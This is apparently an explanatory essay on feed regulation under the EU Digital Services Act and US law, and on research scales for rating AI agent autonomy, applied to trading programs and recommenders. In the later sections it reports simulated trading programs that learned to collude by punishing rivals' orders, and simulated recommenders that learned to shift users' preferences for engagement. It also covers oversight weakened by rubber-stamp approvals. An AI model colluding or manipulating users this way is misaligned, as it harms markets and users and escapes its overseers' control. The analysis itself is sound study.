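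The Commission's July findings come closest to addressing ranking in its case against Meta. They cover personalised recommendations, infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). The Commission is separately investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram, according to a Romanian report, Ora de Sibiu's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că feedul For You afectează sănătatea mintală* (2026).

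By early December 2026, the Commission had apparently fined no company for how it ranks a social media feed. This may be because the law is new, or because it is hard to prove that a design causes harm. The public also has difficulty checking the Commission's reasoning. Alaphilippe (2026) recounts in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that the Commission first withheld its decision on X, arguing that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate. Republicans on a US House committee released the decision instead.

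### The American approach

The United States has no comparable federal law on how feeds rank posts. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted content moderation. The Supreme Court's majority wrote that a platform makes expressive choices when it applies its own standards to select and order posts. The First Amendment's protection of speech therefore limits what a government can require of a feed.

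The majority did not rule on algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of their own. Many feeds use both behaviour and standards, since engineers train a model on users' behaviour and moderators then demote posts that break the rules. States have had more freedom to regulate children's feeds. California and New York have passed laws restricting personalised feeds for minors without a parent's consent, and an industry group has challenged California's law in court.

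The Trump administration and its allies in Congress object to the DSA as well, calling it censorship of American companies and their users. In December 2025, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had overseen the law, from entering the country. Articles 27 and 38 do not require a platform to favour particular opinions. The objection is stronger against Articles 34 and 35, because a company could reduce its legal risk by demoting lawful posts about a disputed subject.

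### Why feeds have no circuit breaker

The DSA has nothing like the order limits, kill switches and circuit breakers used in trading. Its closest provision to a trading halt is Article 36, which lets the Commission require very large platforms to act in a serious crisis, though the companies choose the measures.

Trading is easier to limit than a recommendation feed because orders and prices are numerical. There is no agreed measure of how dangerous a feed is, and a sudden rise in angry posts could be a manipulation campaign or a justified reaction to a massacre. A regulator that could halt a feed at such a moment would also have power over political speech.

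Meta's emergency measures in 2020 showed that temporary limits are technically possible. But Meta decided when to start and end them, and how much to tell the public.

Requiring platforms to keep better records, as high-frequency trading firms must, would be less risky than halting their recommendation systems. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to keep the documents behind their risk assessments for three years, but it does not explicitly require them to log each ranking or every change to the weights. During its investigations, the European Commission has had to issue separate orders to TikTok in December 2024 and X in January 2025 to preserve evidence.

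## Telling automated influence from autonomous decision-making

Staff at trading firms seldom approve individual orders, and nobody approves each ranking in a feed. Whether that makes the programs autonomous depends on the test used. Researchers have proposed several tests, mainly for AI agents, and these give different results even for simple trading programs. The disagreement matters because people easily mistake a program's large effect on prices or opinions for a sign that it decides for itself.

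### How much oversight the system needs

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapted a scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. The "principal" in their scale is whoever directs the system, usually a person or group.

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
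| A.0 | Act only as the principal dictates |
| A.1 | Carry out one automated task, while the principal directly oversees everything else |
| A.2 | Carry out a range of tasks, while the principal stays engaged and ready to take over |
| A.3 | Do most tasks independently, but rely on the principal for critical decisions |
| A.4 | Do everything independently in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them |
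| A.5 | Do everything without oversight or control |

Waymo's driverless cars are rated A.4 for autonomy, and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is rated A.3. The chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 gets only A.2 because people have to start each task and check the results.

A separate scale, from E.0 to E.5, rates a system's power to affect its surroundings, combining how much the system can change with how much those surroundings matter to people. AlphaGo scores E.1 because it can change only a game of Go. ChatGPT-3.5 is rated less autonomous than AlphaGo but scores E.2, because its answers can influence what people think and do.

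The autonomy grade depends on what counts as the system's job. The program that splits up a pension fund's sale does nearly all of the job alone if the job is to sell those shares. If the job is to manage the fund's money, the program carries out one automated task and belongs at A.1.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) also starts from the driving scale but reserves level 0 for hard-coded tasks, such as a factory robot arm that repeats the same movements even when the part it should pick up is missing. A program that sold 1,000 shares every minute regardless of the market would also be at level 0, even if it ran all day unsupervised.

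### What is left for the user to do

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent's autonomy by the role its developers leave to the user. The trading examples below are invented.

| Level | User's role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The trader plans the trade, and the agent looks up figures on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The trader and the agent divide the work, and the trader can take over any part |
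| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks for the trader's advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs approval for something important, such as an order above $1 million |
| 5 | Observer | The trader can read a log of what the agent did and use an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a choice its developers make, not simply a result of how capable the agent is. They illustrate this with an agent that has to report on the economic impact of generative AI. They keep its model, tools and instructions the same at all five levels of autonomy and vary only how much it involves the user.

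They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs constantly in the background without supervision.

One proposed way to measure an agent's level of autonomy is to let it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reaches the pass mark, it is at level 5. If not, the testers repeat the tasks with a person who gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent passes.

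This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which can differ from how much supervision it gets. A poor trading agent would fail without help and receive a low level, even if its developer had left it running unsupervised. The result also depends on the tasks, since an agent may be good at splitting orders but poor at choosing what to buy.

### What the code allows

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, read an agent's code instead of running it, which is cheaper and avoids the risk of the agent doing harm during the test. They score five features:

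| Feature | Least autonomous | Most autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the computer it runs on |
| Flow of work | Fixed in advance | No set end |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user |
| Monitoring | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs |

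Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, free software for making AI agents. Eight could run any code, and seven never consulted the user. Agreement between the researchers was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Actions were hard to score partly because developers can add their own tools, which makes the range of possible actions hard to determine from the code.

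Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that inspecting an agent's code cannot reveal behaviour that emerges only when the agent is running. Feng and colleagues object that it also misses how users and agents interact in practice. Knight Capital's failure illustrates a related limit, since reading the router's new code would not have revealed that one of the eight servers was still running the old code.

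### Whether the system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as something that would change how it behaves if its actions affected the world differently.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. If it tries to go right, its chance of finding the cheese is:

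*0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%*

Now suppose someone changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time. Going right then succeeds 30% of the time and going left 70%. A mouse that has had enough trials to learn about the change will start going left, so it passes the test.

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not count as an agent. It reduces the flow of water very well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat alone does not count either, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. However, designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

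Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the finished program, with its learning switched off, generally does not. They acknowledge that this conclusion depends on what an investigator includes in the description of the system. In one of their examples, the same learning system contains two agents when described in detail and one when described more coarsely.

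### Three programs and three rankings

Suppose a fund uses one of three programs, and consider how each test would grade them:

- **A timer** sells 1,000 shares a minute until an order is complete.
- **A trained trader** chooses the fund's trades using a strategy it learned earlier. Its learning is now off, and staff step in only when markets are unusual.
- **A language-model agent** reads the news, plans trades and places orders, but needs a person's approval for any order above $1 million.

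| Test | Timer | Trained trader | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.1 | A.4 | A.3 |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 5 | Level 5 | Level 4 |
| Cihon and colleagues | Few possible actions; never consults a person | Much the same as the timer | More possible actions; sometimes consults a person |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent | Not an agent without its training process | Probably an agent |

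The trained trader ranks as the most autonomous on the oversight scale but ties with the timer on the user-role scale. Only the language-model agent clearly passes the adaptation test, because it can read that the market's rules have changed and revise its plan without retraining, at least if it interprets the text correctly.

Reading the code shows little difference between the timer and the trained trader, because both can only send orders and both do so without checking with a person. The trained trader stores what it has learned as numbers inside its model, which this method doesn't examine.

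The comparison is slightly unfair because the user-role scale covers only systems that contain an AI model, which would exclude the timer. Still, the timer's high grade shows that the scale can rate a program highly when it runs unsupervised only because it has almost nothing to decide.

### Five questions to ask about a system

No single score can separate automated influence from autonomous decision-making while researchers disagree about what to measure. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that "agent" still has no standard definition. OpenAI emphasises doing tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic emphasises a model's control over its own process and tools. Lassiter and Bent group ways of evaluating agents into five categories: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time.

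For trading programs and feeds, it is more useful to ask five narrower questions, each of which has an answer that somebody could check:

1. **Who set the goal?** A system that people have told what to maximise has less autonomy than one that forms its own goals, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place at the top of a separate scale of goal complexity.
2. **How wide is its choice of actions?** Choosing among 15 order sizes is much narrower than being able to run any code.
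3. **Does its behaviour change through learning?** If so, the people who approved it may not know what it will do next.
4. **Can a person intervene in time?** An off switch is little use if the damage takes less time than finding the switch.
5. **How long does it run without instruction?** This is weak evidence by itself, since a thermostat can run for years.

None of the questions is about how much the system changes prices or opinions. The table gives rough answers for typical systems. The answers for the reinforcement-learning trader and the language-model trading agent rely mainly on simulations, because there is little public evidence of how such programs behave in real markets.

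| System | Who set the goal | Choice of actions | Learning | Can a person intervene in time? | Time without instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-splitting program | A trader, for each order | Narrow: timing, size and price of small orders | Little, mostly in forecasts | Usually, if it spreads the order over hours | Minutes to a day |
| Market maker | The trading firm | Narrow: prices and sizes of offers | Some, mostly in forecasts | Not for single offers; staff can stop the program | A trading session |
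| Reinforcement-learning trader | Its developers, through the reward | Narrow in the simulations | Yes, at least during training | Perhaps, but staff may not recognise a problem | Very long in simulations |
| Language-model trading agent | The user, in written instructions | Wide: research, planning and orders | Can adapt to what it reads | Yes, if it needs approval and the person really checks | Depends on its permissions |
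| Feed ranker | Company managers and engineers | Narrow: which existing posts to show, and in what order | Yes, from users' reactions | Not for single rankings; staff can change the formula | Until staff next change it |
| Trend list | The company | Narrow: which topics to list, and in what order | Some, in the final ordering | Staff can remove a topic, often after people have seen it | Until staff next change it |
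| AI-run account | The operator | Wide: what to write, whom to answer and when | Can adapt to replies | The operator can; the platform must first detect it | Varies, and outsiders rarely know |

People set the goal in every row. The two systems built on language models have the widest choice of actions, but there is no good evidence yet that either has moved prices or opinions more than the feed ranker or the older trading programs have.

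### Systems that are hard to place

A market maker's program may cancel an offer within microseconds, too fast for anyone to approve the cancellation. This speed removes the chance to intervene but gives the program no extra discretion. An airbag likewise inflates before a driver could agree to it, under conditions its designers set in advance. Speed does make the quality of the rules more important, because nobody can correct a bad one in the moment.

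Retraining makes it harder to distinguish a fixed program from a learning one. A trading program that learns only during nightly retraining cannot adapt during the day but may behave differently the next morning. If no one reviews the update before it goes live, it makes sense to judge the program and its training process together, as Kenton and colleagues do for the thermostat and its designers.

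Feed rankers raise the same problem. Kenton and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal to stop recommenders from trying to change people's opinions. The system would aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than actual clicks. Since nothing the system did to the user could alter that model, it would supposedly have no incentive to influence the user.

But engineers commonly build such a model from past clicks. If people started reacting differently to recommended posts, the data would change, then the predictions, and then the recommendations. The system as a whole would be adapting to how its recommendations affect people, which Kenton and colleagues treat as a sign that it influences them in a goal-directed way.

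This is a good reason not to call a recommender harmless based on a diagram of its goal. It is a weaker reason to think that a system like X's has the goal of changing opinions, since X's formula counts only predicted reactions to the post itself.

Outsiders often lack the facts to judge how autonomous an AI-run account is. The University of Zurich researchers who posted AI-written comments on Reddit said they had checked each one first, but readers could not have told if the same model had posted similar comments with nobody checking. The Turkish accounts that faked trends had almost no autonomy, since they posted random words on command, but they often pushed keywords to the top of the trending list.

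An agent can also run in practice as if nobody could intervene, even when a person could. Feng and colleagues warn of "meaningless rubber stamping", where a user stops paying attention and approves everything. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study in which some people misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

### Why large influence does not imply autonomy

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

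1. A system's influence is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it.
2. A system's autonomy is its ability to choose how to act, over some range of situations, without human direction or approval.
3. The difference a system makes depends partly on things outside it, such as how much money people put behind it, how many people use it and how others react.
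4. Those things can change while the system's choices, and people's control over them, stay the same.
5. So a system's influence can grow while its autonomy does not, and large influence is not enough to show that a system is autonomous.

Citigroup's mistaken order in 2022 shows how an algorithm's influence can grow without the algorithm becoming more autonomous. Because of a typing mistake and weak controls, the execution algorithm received an order thousands of times larger than the trader intended, and its effect on Swedish share prices was far larger as a result. Its rules and range of choices were the same as they would have been for the intended order.

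The definition of autonomy is the premise most open to dispute. Cihon and colleagues count both impact and oversight as part of it. If they are right, then other things being equal, a system with more impact is by definition more autonomous, and the argument fails.

Their choice to count impact toward autonomy suits their purpose of helping people judge the risks of deploying an agent, because an unsupervised agent that can move money is more dangerous than one that can only chat. The same choice works less well for finding out who made a decision. If impact meant actual consequences, the algorithm would have become more autonomous when the Citigroup trader typed a number in the wrong box.

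In practice, their scores avoid that result because they measure impact by what an agent can do and where, not by how much money is behind it. The range of possible actions is already one of the five questions, so the disagreement is fairly small. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid the problem altogether by scoring autonomy and effect separately.

Another objection is that autonomy and influence often go together. A system that needs no approval can act faster and in more places, so giving it more autonomy may well increase its effect. This is consistent with the argument, which is only that the size of a system's effect doesn't show whether the system is autonomous or not.

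### Is learned behaviour already a decision?

A harder objection is that the simulated traders that learned to collude did exert influence through autonomous decision-making. Nobody told the programs to punish a rival's large order. They learned that strategy on their own and profited from it, and we would call that a decision if a person did it.

A behaviour is not a decision just because nobody specified it. In the Flash Crash, a fund's program sold faster as trading volume rose, and nobody had specified the feedback that followed. The feedback came from the program's fixed rule interacting with other fixed rules, and the program would have followed its rule however badly it served the fund.

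The adaptation test separates these cases better. To apply Kenton and colleagues' method to collusion, which they do not discuss, a researcher would change how orders affect prices and profits, retrain the programs, and see whether they learn something else. Dou and colleagues did much the same when they varied the amount of random trading, and the programs learned to punish large orders only when punishment could work. The programs, together with their training, therefore behave like agents.

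The case for autonomous decision-making is weaker for over-pruning, where both programs stopped placing large orders too soon. This raised their joint profit, but neither program avoided large orders for that reason, so the extra profit is more like a side effect.

The objection therefore holds for one kind of collusion. It is reasonable to say that the punishing programs decided during training how to pursue their goal, but they did not decide what the goal was, which orders they could place or whether to keep trading. The same is true of the simulated recommenders that learned to shift users' preferences because this increased engagement.

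Even so, we cannot infer autonomy from influence. The evidence that the programs made a kind of decision comes from experiments on how their behaviour changed, not from the size of their profits. Over-pruning programs could earn similar profits while showing much less sign of a decision. A regulator who saw only unusually high profits in a real market would not know which kind of program had earned them.

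### What is wrong with influence that is only automated

A system with little autonomy can still do harm, and some of the most serious objections to feeds do not concern autonomy. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2022) define automated influence as using AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them to shape their behaviour. This definition covers personalised feeds and advertising but not ordinary trading algorithms, which respond to prices rather than to data about particular people.

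They examine the objections that automated influence invades privacy, exploits people and manipulates them. Each has a version about what a company does to one person and a version about what the whole system does to society. They find the version about society more convincing every time:

| Objection | Why the individual version is weak | What remains at the level of society |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | People can agree to share their data | If a fifth of people share theirs, a company may be able to infer much about the rest |
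| Exploitation | One person's data is worth almost nothing | Companies alone control what everyone's data is worth together |
| Manipulation | One message rarely changes a person's mind | Small effects on many people can swing a close result |

Benn and Lazar call the last of these stochastic manipulation. Suppose a targeted message has a 1 in 200 chance of changing a voter's choice, and a company shows it to four million voters. It will probably fail with any particular voter, but it should change about 20,000 votes. They worry mainly that a few people can exercise that much power without anyone having authorised it, which they describe as a crisis of legitimacy. They do not think the company gravely wrongs each voter.

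The strength of the manipulation objection depends partly on whether feeds change people's attitudes, and the experiments on feeds found only small effects on political attitudes or none. Benn and Lazar reply that attempts to influence people can do damage even when they fail, because those who believe that others are being manipulated may stop taking those people's opinions seriously. That is plausible, but it would also mean that exaggerated claims about the power of algorithms cause some of the harm.

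These problems can arise without any increase in the system's autonomy, and reducing it would not solve them. When Twitter's system reportedly boosted Elon Musk's posts, it was following a person's wishes more closely than usual. A feed that does exactly what its owner wants gives the owner more power over what people see. Benn and Lazar don't think the answer is simply to hand that power to governments, which already have a great deal.

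### Who is responsible

Calling a system autonomous can hide the people who made the choices. Saying "the algorithm promotes arguments", for example, makes a decision sound like a fact about a machine. It is more informative to say that managers kept a formula that gave 30 points to a comment and 1 to a like, because that is a decision somebody could defend or reverse. The five questions help because answering most of them means identifying who set the goal, allowed the actions, approved the training, held the off switch or left the system running.

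Feng and colleagues give another reason to look for these people. They argue that developers who choose how much autonomy an agent has are responsible for that choice, even if they did not foresee what the agent would do with it. Cihon and colleagues hope that measuring autonomy will make it easier to divide legal liability between an agent's developers and its users.

The opposite mistake is to blame only the person closest to the error. The Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of warnings at once, but the firm's software made that easy. British regulators fined the firm, which had designed those controls. Blaming only "human error" or "the algorithm" would have left out the people responsible for the controls.

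Programs that learn make responsibility harder to assign because nobody may have intended the result. If two firms' programs learned to punish each other's large orders, the engineers at both firms could truthfully say that they had never asked for it. But they would still have chosen the reward, decided to let the programs learn and put them into a market with other people's money at stake. Scoring the programs' autonomy would not settle whether the law should treat that as collusion, negligence or neither.
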